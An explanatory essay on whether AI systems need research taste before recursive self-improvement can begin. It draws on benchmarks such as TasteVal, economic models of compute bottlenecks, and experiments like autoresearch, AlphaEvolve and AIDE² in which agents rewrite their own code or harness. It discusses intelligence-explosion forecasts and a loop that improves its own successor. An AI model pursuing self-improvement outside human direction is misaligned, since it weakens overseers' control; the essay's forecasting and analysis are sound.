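# Does an AI system need research taste before it can improve AI research itself?

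## Research taste, self-improvement and what "necessary" can mean

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. Researchers use the phrase to describe colleagues who seem to know in advance which ideas will work. The term entered AI forecasts because AI systems began to take over writing code and running experiments, while people still made most of the decisions.

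Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next one easier to produce. Forecasters disagree about whether it can start before AI has research taste. Some think it cannot, in which case AI's progress at coding is a poor guide to when the process will start. Others think that speed, many attempts, automatic scoring and human direction can substitute for taste, in which case existing systems might be enough. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "taste", "self-improvement" and "need" in different senses.

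### One project from start to finish

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI systems' research taste, describes a sample project that shows the difference between deciding what to do and doing it. A small language model has to learn nine languages, from German and Mandarin to Basque and Zulu. The available data is about 5 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) of unfiltered web text, full of menus, cookie notices and spam. The model may train on only 500 million of these tokens, and the task is to choose which documents to use and in what order.

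Deciding what to work on is the part of research taste called problem selection, and it had to happen before any of this could start. Jaffe and Sherburn decided that the problem was worth working on when they wrote the task. They also defined success as the lowest average prediction error on text the model has not seen. Each language counts equally, so Zulu weighs as much as Mandarin although the pool holds about 120 times more Mandarin. In a company, the project would have had to be chosen over every other use of the same people and chips.

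The next step is to design an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between a Researcher, who makes the decisions, and a Coder, who implements them. In their example, the Researcher first trains on equal shares of all nine languages, about 55.5 million tokens each, with no filtering, and uses the result as a baseline. The pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the Zulu text has to repeat between four and five times. Another researcher might have removed the spam first. Measuring the unfiltered case first and asking for each language's error separately are choices of experimental taste, the part of research taste used to choose experiments for a given problem and interpret their results.

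The Coder, which in *TasteVal* is always the same AI system, then writes the program that assembles the 500 million tokens, starts the training run, fixes whatever breaks, computes the scores and writes a report. All of this is implementation, which means writing code, debugging and running experiments that someone has already chosen. Jaffe and Sherburn use two AI monitors to keep the Coder to implementation. One rejects any experiment description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other sends back any report in which the Coder includes an interpretation or a suggestion for the next experiment.

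The Researcher has to interpret the nine error figures in the report. If the error for Zulu is high, the repetition may have done harm, the Zulu pages may be mostly junk, or 12 million tokens may be too few, and each diagnosis calls for a different next experiment. The Researcher also has to judge whether a small gain in a later run is real or an accident of document order. These judgments again take experimental taste, as does most of the decision about what to do next. Deciding whether to drop the data question and work on something else would be problem selection.

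These choices are valuable because experimental compute, the computing power a laboratory can use to run research experiments, is limited. In this project it comes to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, and a Researcher who chooses well makes more progress in those hours. The project also has a verifier, an automatic check of whether an attempt succeeded, such as a test score or a proof checker. The Researcher can therefore try something, look at the score and try again without knowing why it worked. Problem selection has no verifier, because no scoring script can determine by the end of the week whether multilingual data was the right thing to study.

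Parv Mahajan and colleagues make the same distinction in *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste, but they call problem selection "strategic taste" and experimental taste "tactical taste". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model for forecasting AI progress, includes both under research taste. The distinction matters when interpreting evidence, because a system can be good at one and poor at the other, and *TasteVal* measures only experimental taste.

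Real work seldom separates implementation from taste as cleanly as a benchmark does. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how its staff's assignments change with experience. A newcomer fixes a broken export button, someone with more experience finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. The network problem is hard to classify because the goal is fixed but the method is not, so the job mixes implementation with a good deal of experimental taste.

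### Improving, and getting better at improving

The idea that machines might improve machines is much older than the debate about taste. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers restates the argument as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

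Good's definition includes research taste, because choosing problems and interpreting results are intellectual activities and his machine surpasses people at all such activities. His argument therefore does not cover a machine that codes better than any human but chooses problems worse. Good did recognise this kind of uneven ability in a remark reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, where he said that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation and people have the advantage in imagination.

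Even an AI system with research taste may not set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that good ideas may become harder to find, or some other input may run short. Suppose a laboratory with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its algorithms. If each doubling takes a quarter less time than the last, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then just under 7, and in theory infinitely many fit into 48 months. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate rises as the technology improves, with no growth in labour, chips or any other outside input. If each doubling instead takes a quarter longer than the last, the doublings take 12 months, then 15, then almost 19. Progress is then "fizzling out", in their terms,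 even though AI may be contributing to AI research at every step.

Forecasters often track this kind of progress as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, not counting gains from better chips.

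A single improvement, even a large one, raises effective compute only once, and a fixed amount of help from AI also gives a one-time gain. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up research, so an assistant that cuts a ten-week project to five weeks gives an uplift of 2. If the uplift stays at 2, the laboratory works at twice its old speed but never accelerates further. Recursive improvement requires the better AI that comes out of the research to make the next round of research easier, and the acceleration is self-sustaining only if this effect outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

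Small experimental systems already show the difference between improving and getting better at improving. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent (a program built around a language model) that rewrites its own code. The system keeps an archive of past versions, selects some to produce modified copies of themselves, and tests the copies. The test results are treated as enough evidence that a change helps, so nobody has to prove or even understand why it does. Because the tests are coding tasks and so is self-modification, a version that scores better also tends to be better at producing the next version.

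Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hyperagents* that this overlap is specific to coding. A program that gets better at writing poetry does not thereby get better at rewriting its own code. The earlier system also relied on a fixed procedure, written by people, to decide what to change. Zhang and colleagues built a version that can revise this procedure too. Among other changes, it gave itself a persistent memory and a way of tracking its own performance, and the revised procedure remained useful when they moved it to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. So the system did get better at making improvements. But the underlying language model, the tasks, the evaluation method and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents all stayed fixed, and Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown improvement that speeds itself up.

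Most systems called recursive self-improvement do less than this. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveys 45 of them and reports that the procedure for making improvements is almost always a fixed program, so "nothing improves the loop". In 69% of these systems, progress means a better result against a target that a machine can check.

Definitions of self-improvement also differ on how much of the work AI has to do. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Cunningham and colleagues ask only whether progress accelerates while human labour and other outside inputs stay constant. A laboratory that kept its staff at 500 researchers could meet their condition even if all 500 were still choosing the problems.

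### Three readings of "necessary"

The claim that AI needs research taste before it can improve AI research can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

On the strict reading, it is impossible for an AI without research taste of its own to drive a self-sustaining loop, however many chips it has and however long it runs. Anthropic discusses a similar objection, that without the judgement to choose problems, Claude is a capable assistant but could not drive AI progress on its own. A single counterexample would refute the strict reading. Taste comes in degrees, and any system that proposes experiments a little better than at random has some, so "without taste" has to mean below some level, which the person making the claim should specify. The claim also becomes empty if every rule for keeping what works counts as taste, since every search needs such a rule.

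The practical reading is that a loop without taste might exist but would stall early or stay too slow to matter, for instance because most of the experimental compute would go to experiments not worth running. Cunningham and colleagues have something like this in mind when they list "lack of taste" among the possible bottlenecks, because if AI can do only some parts of research, the parts left to people hold back the rest. The AI Futures Project expects further gains in coding to matter less and less as experimental compute runs short, which leaves better use of each experiment as the main source of speed. Whether the practical reading is right depends on quantities, so someone could reasonably accept it for today's supply of chips and reject it for one a hundred times larger.

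On the third reading, which might be called the supply reading, someone or something must supply taste, but it need not be the AI. People can pick the problems and judge the results while AI does everything in between. Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good taste, because each person would be steering far more work than before. People can also supply taste in advance, by writing the test that an automatic loop then tries to pass. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, separates the problem of verifying an improvement from the prior problem of choosing what deserves evaluation. A verifier helps with the first problem, but somebody still has to choose what to check.

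Whether a loop under human direction counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. It does not count under Anthropic's definition, which requires the AI to be fully autonomous, but anyone who insists on that definition excludes human direction only by how they define the term. It can count under Cunningham and colleagues' condition, provided that a staff of constant size can keep up with the choices it has to make.

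A hypothetical case shows that the strict reading can be false while the practical and supply readings hold. A cruder relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own code blindly and keeps whatever raises its score on a test of speed that people wrote. It needs 1,000 attempts to find a useful change, and it never gets better at guessing. But each useful change cuts the time it takes to produce and test the next 1,000 attempts by a tenth. As long as that continues, the loop accelerates without added chips or people and without any taste in the machine, so the strict reading is false. If an attempt takes a day at first, however, the first ten useful changes take almost eighteen years. Researchers who find one a month would need only ten months, so the practical reading holds. Running many attempts in parallel would shorten the wait but use more experimental compute. The supply reading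 also holds, because the people who wrote the test had already decided that speed was worth improving.

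## The case that self-improvement needs research taste

People who think that AI needs research taste usually accept that AI will reduce the cost of coding experiments to almost nothing. They argue that the chips to run those experiments will still be scarce, so progress will depend on which experiments a laboratory runs and how much it learns from each.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) is part of the research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development until it far surpasses people. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that without better "experiment selection", which they equate with research taste, AI research would hit "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks". The hardware bottleneck is the shortage of chips, and the latency bottleneck is the wait for each experiment to finish. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, extra chips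 only let more experiments run side by side, whereas extra time lets a researcher learn from one result before choosing the next experiment. If each result takes a week, a laboratory can run only 52 successive rounds of experiments a year, however fast its coders are.

Steve Newman expects slower progress than Kokotajlo and Lifland do, but he agrees that choosing experiments well is important. In the discussion under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he writes that "even an army of very fast poor-experiment-choosers might not be worth much". If so, people would still have to choose the experiments.

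Written out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Better AI algorithms come mainly from experiments, because researchers can seldom work out in advance what will succeed.
2. AI can make implementation so fast and cheap that it no longer limits how many experiments a laboratory runs.
3. The supply of experimental compute grows far more slowly than the supply of code, and smaller or cheaper experiments cannot stretch it enough to make up the difference.
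4. Good ideas get harder to find, so a laboratory that runs the same number of experiments with the same skill makes slower and slower progress.
5. People's research taste improves too slowly to offset this.

Progress on a fixed stock of chips would then keep accelerating only if AI had research taste and kept improving it. This supports the practical reading of "necessary" rather than the strict one, since a self-improvement loop without taste could still run slowly or for a while.

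### A laboratory with a thousand runs

Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 1,000 experimental runs a year, and 2% of runs produce a useful improvement. Its engineers can write code for only 400 runs, so it finds 8 improvements a year and leaves much of its compute idle. If AI coders double the engineers' output, the laboratory can do 800 runs and find 16 improvements. Speeding up coding tenfold or even a hundredfold raises the total to only 20, because the laboratory has compute for only 1,000 runs. If it then learns to choose experiments well enough that 4% succeed, it finds 40 improvements with the same compute.

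The hit rate will not stay at 2% by itself. If the easy ideas run out and it falls to 1%, the same 1,000 runs yield 10 finds instead of 20, and the laboratory has to become twice as good at choosing ideas to make up the difference.

The example understates the value of coding a little, because fast coders also help a laboratory use its chips well. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does coding tasks 30 times faster than a company's best engineer and runs 30 copies for every researcher at the company. They guess that it would speed up coding about a hundredfold and research as a whole about fivefold. Much of the fivefold gain comes from concentrating chips on the most valuable project. Ordinarily a team that gets five times the compute goes only about 1.5 times faster, because its chips sit idle while people write the next experiment. With almost instant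 coding, it could go about five times faster. Catching bugs before a run and stopping failed runs early would multiply the speed by another 1.2 to 2.

A fivefold gain is large enough that someone who doubts that coding alone can do much should take it seriously. But these gains have a limit, because chips can't be used beyond full capacity and better debugging adds nothing once the bugs are gone.

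Better taste can speed up research more than faster implementation can, because it multiplies the value of every run. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that an AI system with very good experiment selection could more than double the pace of research even if implementation took half of researchers' time and got no faster. They also asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster their company would go if everyone were as good as its best people rather than its median ones. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which experiment selection alone accounted for 3.25. These were friends' guesses about a situation none of them had seen, so they are mainly evidence that insiders think taste matters.

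Even so, a hit rate cannot exceed 100%. In the example, a laboratory that never chose a bad experiment would make 1,000 finds, fifty times the original 20. To gain more than that, it would have to choose experiments that lead to bigger improvements, or learn more from each result.

### Where taste comes from

Research output depends on three factors. Throughput is how many experiments a laboratory completes and how much data they produce. Modelling efficiency is how much general insight the laboratory draws from each observation. Exploration quality is how informative its experiments are. Automated coding raises throughput until the laboratory's chips are in full use. Experimental taste raises both modelling efficiency and exploration quality.

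Careful reasoning can improve exploration quality too. A researcher with weak instincts may still arrive at a good experiment by thinking about a plan for long enough, and AI can think for a very long time. But the reasoning has to start from some sense of what a promising proposal looks like, and people get that sense from experience. Young animals have an evolved instinct for play that guides them towards useful experiments with their own bodies, but nobody is born with an instinct for which measurement of a new material will be informative. Scientists learn this by working in a field and have to relearn much of it when they change fields, although general habits such as open-mindedness carry over. Taste also goes out of date, and does so quickly in a field that changes as fast as AI.

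Language models can learn some research taste from their training text, which contains many hints about how researchers design experiments. A laboratory could add its own research logs and interviews with its experts. Still, researchers leave much of what they know unwritten, so AI would probably also have to learn by doing research. Many copies can share their observations and together gather more experience than any person could in a lifetime. But they would have to run experiments to get this experience, which would use some of the compute that research taste is meant to save.

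AI might learn more than people do from each experiment, or make up for weak taste with much longer deliberation. If neither works well, AI will tend to develop taste after a large increase in throughput, and fast implementation will have helped it do so.

### Measuring judgement apart from coding

If AI needs research taste to improve itself, rising scores on coding tests are weak evidence of how close it is to driving its own improvement. Yilin Huang argues in a 2026 position paper that benchmarks of AI research should measure research judgement separately. Jaffe and Sherburn built *TasteVal* on the distinction between implementation and research taste, for which they cite Huang.

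Most tests have focused on implementation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists SWE-Bench, MLE-Bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench as well-known evaluations of AI research ability, and describes current evaluations as mostly about software engineering. Testing a whole project does not isolate research taste either, because a poor final score may come from a bad idea or from bad code. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) therefore gives separate scores for what the agent chose to pursue, whether it turned that choice into a valid result, and how it used feedback afterwards. All three scores come from automatic checks during the project, which makes them reproducible but limits the method to problems that have such checks.

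In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running Claude models, and further credits for chips. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents understood the questions and proposed much the same directions as the original authors, but they dismissed those ideas after testing them on small handmade and synthetic datasets. They gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

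This is what good implementation with poor taste would look like, and a second run with a different model and different software failed in nearly all the same ways. But the evidence is only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The main model, Claude Opus 4.8, is also no longer among the strongest. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the later Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute more efficiently than their best human experts, although on tasks with quick automatic scores.

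The agents also finished with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, so the study gives no evidence that compute was the limit. It does support the claim that implementation is not enough.

### How hard taste would be to get

People who agree that taste is necessary can still expect self-improvement at very different times, because they disagree about how hard taste is to acquire. Newman calls choosing better experiments "a relatively advanced skill" that AI will probably acquire well after it can implement them. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already match the best human researchers at everything else. If it didn't, they estimated that people working without AI help on fixed hardware would need about four years to close the gap. Their median for the whole step, with AI help, was about four months.

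Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the missing skills might require little more than new training exercises. For example, an AI system could practise predicting the results of experiments, or reading old papers and guessing which lines of research produced breakthroughs over the following six months. Such exercises are hard to grade reliably, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that the gap was a scientific problem rather than an engineering one.

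In *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, Kokotajlo makes the more ambitious argument that AI could have far better research taste than any living person. He estimates that the very best human researchers have perhaps ten times as much taste as those at the 90th percentile, with no sign that the best are close to a limit. Yet the two groups have almost the same brain size, genes and amount of experience. If such small differences produce such a large gap, a population trillions of times bigger should contain people far better than anyone alive. AI designs that differ from the brain by more than people differ from one another should do better still. At the extreme, a researcher with enough taste could infer the next design from existing results, without new experiments.

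If AI could use this room for improvement, the result might be a "Tastularity." Research doubles the taste of an AI researcher that is already as good as a top human expert, and the improved AI then works on doubling it again. If each doubling takes less time than the last, taste improves faster and faster until conditions change. Kokotajlo adds that even if gains in taste cannot sustain this acceleration alone, they would combine with gains in speed, numbers and coding skill, which together might sustain it.

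The argument makes it plausible that AI can have much better taste than people, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly AI would get there. Even if taste can improve a great deal, each doubling could take longer than the last, and we can't infer the cost of training a better AI from differences between people. The tenfold gap is uncertain, because luck, good colleagues and access to chips also shaped the careers of famous researchers. There must also be some limit to inference from old results, since taste cannot recover information that past experiments do not contain.

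In a reply, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that taste could modestly raise the returns to better algorithms. He tentatively guesses that AI's research output rises with the 1.3th power of algorithmic improvement, so doubling algorithmic efficiency would give about 2.5 times as much research labour instead of twice as much. He thinks training for taste would be somewhat tricky but "doesn't seem that hard". A laboratory could have an AI system predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, large and small, then use the predictions to skip experiments with obvious outcomes and run the most informative ones. No human trainee could practise on that many, and the feedback is clean because each experiment eventually produces a result.

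A less optimistic view is that AI has improved faster at proofs and code than at long-term research taste because a model can check its partial work in mathematics and programming. It can check whether a step follows or whether the code handles an unusual input. Training on such tasks also makes the model better at judging whether an attempt is going well. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason at length from a single rule that rewarded correct answers, and its responses grew from a few hundred tokens to ten thousand. There is currently no comparable way for a model to check whether a research direction will prove worthwhile in three years.

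On this view, a model that lacks taste needs agency, because learners improve mainly at the choices they make themselves. In an experiment by Held and Hein, one kitten walked around a chamber while another rode in a gondola and saw the same things. Only the kitten that walked learned to coordinate its movements with what it saw. Most of a language model's training resembles riding in the gondola, since the model predicts text that other people chose and has no influence on what it sees next. To acquire taste, it would have to choose projects, carry them out and deal with the consequences, preferably from early in its training.

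This conflicts with Greenblatt's proposal. If predicting results is enough to teach taste, a laboratory can produce it with ordinary training methods and a large archive of experiments. If taste comes only from directing whole projects, the feedback is slow and expensive, and the longest projects provide the least feedback. The kitten experiment doesn't settle this, because the kittens were learning to move rather than to judge research. The two positions may also apply to different skills. Prediction seems well suited to teaching experimental taste, where results arrive within days, but much less suited to teaching how to choose problems.

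### Whether compute can be stretched

The weakest premise is that a laboratory cannot get more experiments from the same compute by making them smaller or more efficient. In the earlier example, halving the compute per run allows 2,000 runs and gives 40 finds at the old 2% hit rate, as many as doubling the hit rate would. If each run used one-fiftieth of the compute and still gave the same information, the laboratory would make 1,000 finds with no improvement in taste.

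Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that running smaller experiments where possible would speed up research by a factor of only 1.2 to 2. But some of their other evidence suggests that researchers can cope fairly well with less compute. Six AI safety researchers, asked informally, gave a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for work at the leading companies, which is still a smaller drop than the 90% cut in compute.

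Tom Davidson disputes the premise at length in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists often model output with a formula in which ρ measures how easily one input can replace another. When ρ is negative, a fixed input sets a ceiling on output. If labour and compute have equal weight, unlimited research labour on today's chips could speed up progress by at most a factor of 2^(−1/ρ). An estimate from American manufacturing, ρ = −0.4, puts that limit at about 6, which would stop an intelligence explosion early.

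Davidson doubts that a figure from factories applies to AI research, because factories cannot run small versions of their experiments and the estimates cover adding more workers, not making them smarter or faster. He also points out that laboratories need experiments rather than compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Over the past ten years, the world has been able to run fewer and fewer experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because those runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Algorithmic progress has not slowed down in that time, which weakens the objection that only experiments of that size count.

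Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. Limited compute would then do little to prevent an explosion from starting, but could well stop it after efficiency had improved by a factor of a few hundred or a few thousand. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

This is a good reply to the claim that scarce compute rules out rapid self-improvement. It is a weaker reply to the case for taste, because several of Davidson's ways to get more from limited compute, including better ideas, better-designed experiments and stopping bad runs early, depend at least partly on experimental taste. In the discussion of Newman's essay, Greenblatt suggests that much better taste combined with perfect implementation could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. Newman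 later conceded, in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, that he had misunderstood parts of the forecast, but he still found the very high speed-ups hard to accept.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to replace the factory figures with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if researchers can readily make up for missing compute and below 1 if they cannot. They got 2.58 when they counted raw compute, and −0.10 when they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

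The answer depends almost entirely on which quantity is scarce, and the data don't show which one is. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, which makes the near-zero estimate especially fragile. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but it cites Whitfill and Wu, so it is not separate evidence.

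In their model, researchers who can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the full size get 1,000 times as many experiments. But if the fraction stays at a thousandth, this is a one-time gain and does not change the conditions for an explosion. For the gain to continue, AI would have to learn to draw conclusions from ever smaller runs, which would itself be an improvement in experimental taste.

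The benefits of some important ideas may not show up in small runs. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a study that separated algorithmic advances that help at every scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. On a small version of GPT-2, three advances of the first kind together cut training compute by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50, but only at large scale. Josephson estimates that advances that need a lot of compute account for perhaps 99% of all historical gains. That estimate depends heavily on the transformer and its descendants. The researchers ran tests only on the small model and relied on the literature for how advances perform at larger scales. They also left out the later stages of training, where experiments are often smaller.

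Josephson accepts that laboratories do not need constant full-size runs, because medium-sized ones guided by theory and researchers' taste probably give enough signal. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs, shows why that guidance matters. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models with memory to spare, and its benefits were not obvious. It became important once models grew. An automated search that ran only small experiments and kept whatever improved the score might well have discarded it, unless someone had foreseen that memory would become a problem or tested it in a large run.

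## The case that self-improvement can proceed without it

People who think AI can improve AI research without good taste of its own make three independent arguments. One is that a system can try many changes and keep whatever scores better, so it needs little sense of which will work. Another is that automating implementation alone may speed research up enough to matter. The third is that people can keep choosing the direction while AI does the rest.

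### Search in place of judgement

Search needs a way to try a change using few resources and a verifier that can detect whether the change helped. With both, a system can improve even if most of its proposals are bad, because the verifier rejects them. This counts against the strict reading of "necessary", under which no loop can sustain itself unless the AI has taste. If search is also fast and uses few resources, it counts against the practical reading too.

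The best-known example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, made public in March 2026. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how it works. An AI coding agent changes a training script and uses it to train a small language model for five minutes. The agent then checks a single measure of how well the model predicts text it has not seen. If the measure has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it restores the old script and tries something else.

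Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, a success rate of under 3%. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster, measured by the time needed to match GPT-2 on a machine with eight H100 chips. The previous record on the leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) was 2.02 hours, and the 20 changes cut it to about 1.8 hours.

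Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search for better model designs and settings, often by random variation. Karpathy answered that one such method was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can look things up. His answer is a good defence of autoresearch, but it weakens the argument from search. If a language model's proposals are so much better than random ones, its sense of what might work, which is a form of taste, is contributing a good deal.

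On Hacker News, a technology forum, Karpathy conceded that without more specific instructions the agent mostly did something like adjusting numerical settings. One commenter replied that a conventional statistical search would have found most of those changes much faster. If so, those gains needed hardly any taste, but they were also of a limited kind. According to the *nanochat* leaderboard, just before autoresearch, two human contributors had cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 by switching to a different training dataset. That saved 27%, more than twice as much as the agent's 20 changes combined.

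Small ideas can still add up to a large improvement. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. METR rated each record by how hard the idea behind it was to see. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as upgrading a software library or changing a schedule, made training about 21 times faster. Successive speed-ups multiply, so the deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed only a further factor of about 1.5.

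The contest is probably the best evidence that research on a well-defined problem can make a lot of progress without great insight. It doesn't show that the contributors lacked taste, though. An idea can look shallow once someone has found it and still have been hard to pick out from many others, and the contest has no record of the attempts that failed. Results on a model this small may also be weak evidence about large ones, although one of the breakthroughs, a training method called Muon, has since been used in much larger models.

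AI agents shared the credit for four of the records. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but found them similar to other recent entries. One of the agents discovered a setting that the code had silently ignored for months. It is unclear how closely people directed these agents, and agents working without human direction may do much worse. Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench*, a summary of a benchmark based on months of human progress, reports that autoresearch and two leading coding agents mostly tuned settings and recovered only 9.3% of that progress.

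Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies the same kind of loop to a frontier laboratory's own code. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese-language explainer, describes the steps. A fast version of Google's Gemini model proposes many changes to a program, and a stronger version works out others in more depth. An automatic evaluator scores the results, and an evolutionary algorithm decides which programs to modify next. AlphaEvolve produced a 23% speedup in one of the matrix-multiplication routines used to train Gemini, which shortened the model's training by about 1%.

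AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so the system helped to improve its own successor. But a laboratory would need 69 successive 1% cuts to halve its training time. The speed of a routine is also unusually easy to measure, and testing a new one takes little time or compute. In research where each trial takes a day, running 700 trials in a row would take almost two years, and running them in parallel would use scarce compute.

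### Whether the loop gets better at improving

The three loops described so far in the case for search, including the imagined one in the discussion of "necessary", improve something other than the agent's skill at research. AIDE², built by the company Weco, tries to improve that skill. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two loops, one inside the other.

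In the inner loop, a research agent works on a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and building AI agents. It edits code, sees a public score, and repeats this until it has spent a fixed sum of money. It then submits one solution for each task, which the system scores on data the agent has never seen. The agent's grade is the average of these hidden scores.

In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and the grades of earlier versions and proposes a rewrite of the best one. The system runs the new version on all the tasks. If it gets the highest grade so far, the outer agent edits it next. The language models stay the same throughout, so any gain must come from the harness, the code that controls how an agent searches, remembers and checks its work.

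Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent beat its starting version on each of four benchmarks not used in the selection. It also clearly beat the engineers' agent on two of them, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the selection tasks, and roughly matched it on the other two.

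The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. After the rewrites, the final agent divided its attempts among five strategies, giving more to those that had done well without abandoning the rest. Every five steps, it also continued its best solution under a different strategy. These are rules for choosing the next experiment, so the search seems to have produced a little experimental taste. This suggests that a self-improvement loop might acquire some of the taste it needs along the way, rather than needing all of it at the start.

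An agent that is better at research is not necessarily better at improving research agents. In the eight-day run, the engineers' agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, made every proposal. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an improved version should take over this job in a separate "ignition test". The best version from the first 50 steps made the proposals in three new runs of 50 rewrites, and the engineers' agent made them in three others from the same starting point.

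The improved agent's runs ended at an average grade of 0.780 and the engineers' at 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' runs, so it may learn more from each attempt. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each side had only three runs and the results varied widely between runs. AIDE² did find an agent that is better at research, but it is not yet known whether that agent is also better at improving agents.

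卡皮巴拉在硅谷 summarises Weco's four-level scale for such systems. At Level 0, the loop works, but people improve the agent faster. At Level 1, the loop is a better use of resources than human development. Level 2 requires the improved agent to be a stronger improver, and Level 3 requires progress to keep accelerating on the same budget. Weco puts AIDE² at Level 1, but refuting the strict reading would take something like Level 3.

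Other researchers are trying to achieve self-improvement by applying an autoresearch loop to itself. In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), an outer loop reads the code and records of an inner loop, looks for bottlenecks and writes new search procedures for the inner loop. Qingsong Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that in limited settings, systems can improve how they produce later updates, but that existing studies do not show self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

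### Faster implementation alone

The second argument is that AI could improve AI research just by doing the work faster, even if the choice of experiments stayed the same. This is an objection to the practical reading, on which progress would be too slow to matter if AI lacked taste.

Suppose researchers on a ten-week project spend seven weeks writing and debugging code, two waiting for results and one deciding what to try. If AI cuts the coding time to almost nothing, the project takes about three weeks, a 3.3-fold speedup with no improvement in research taste. Better coding systems could add almost nothing to that gain, because the remaining three weeks aren't spent on coding.

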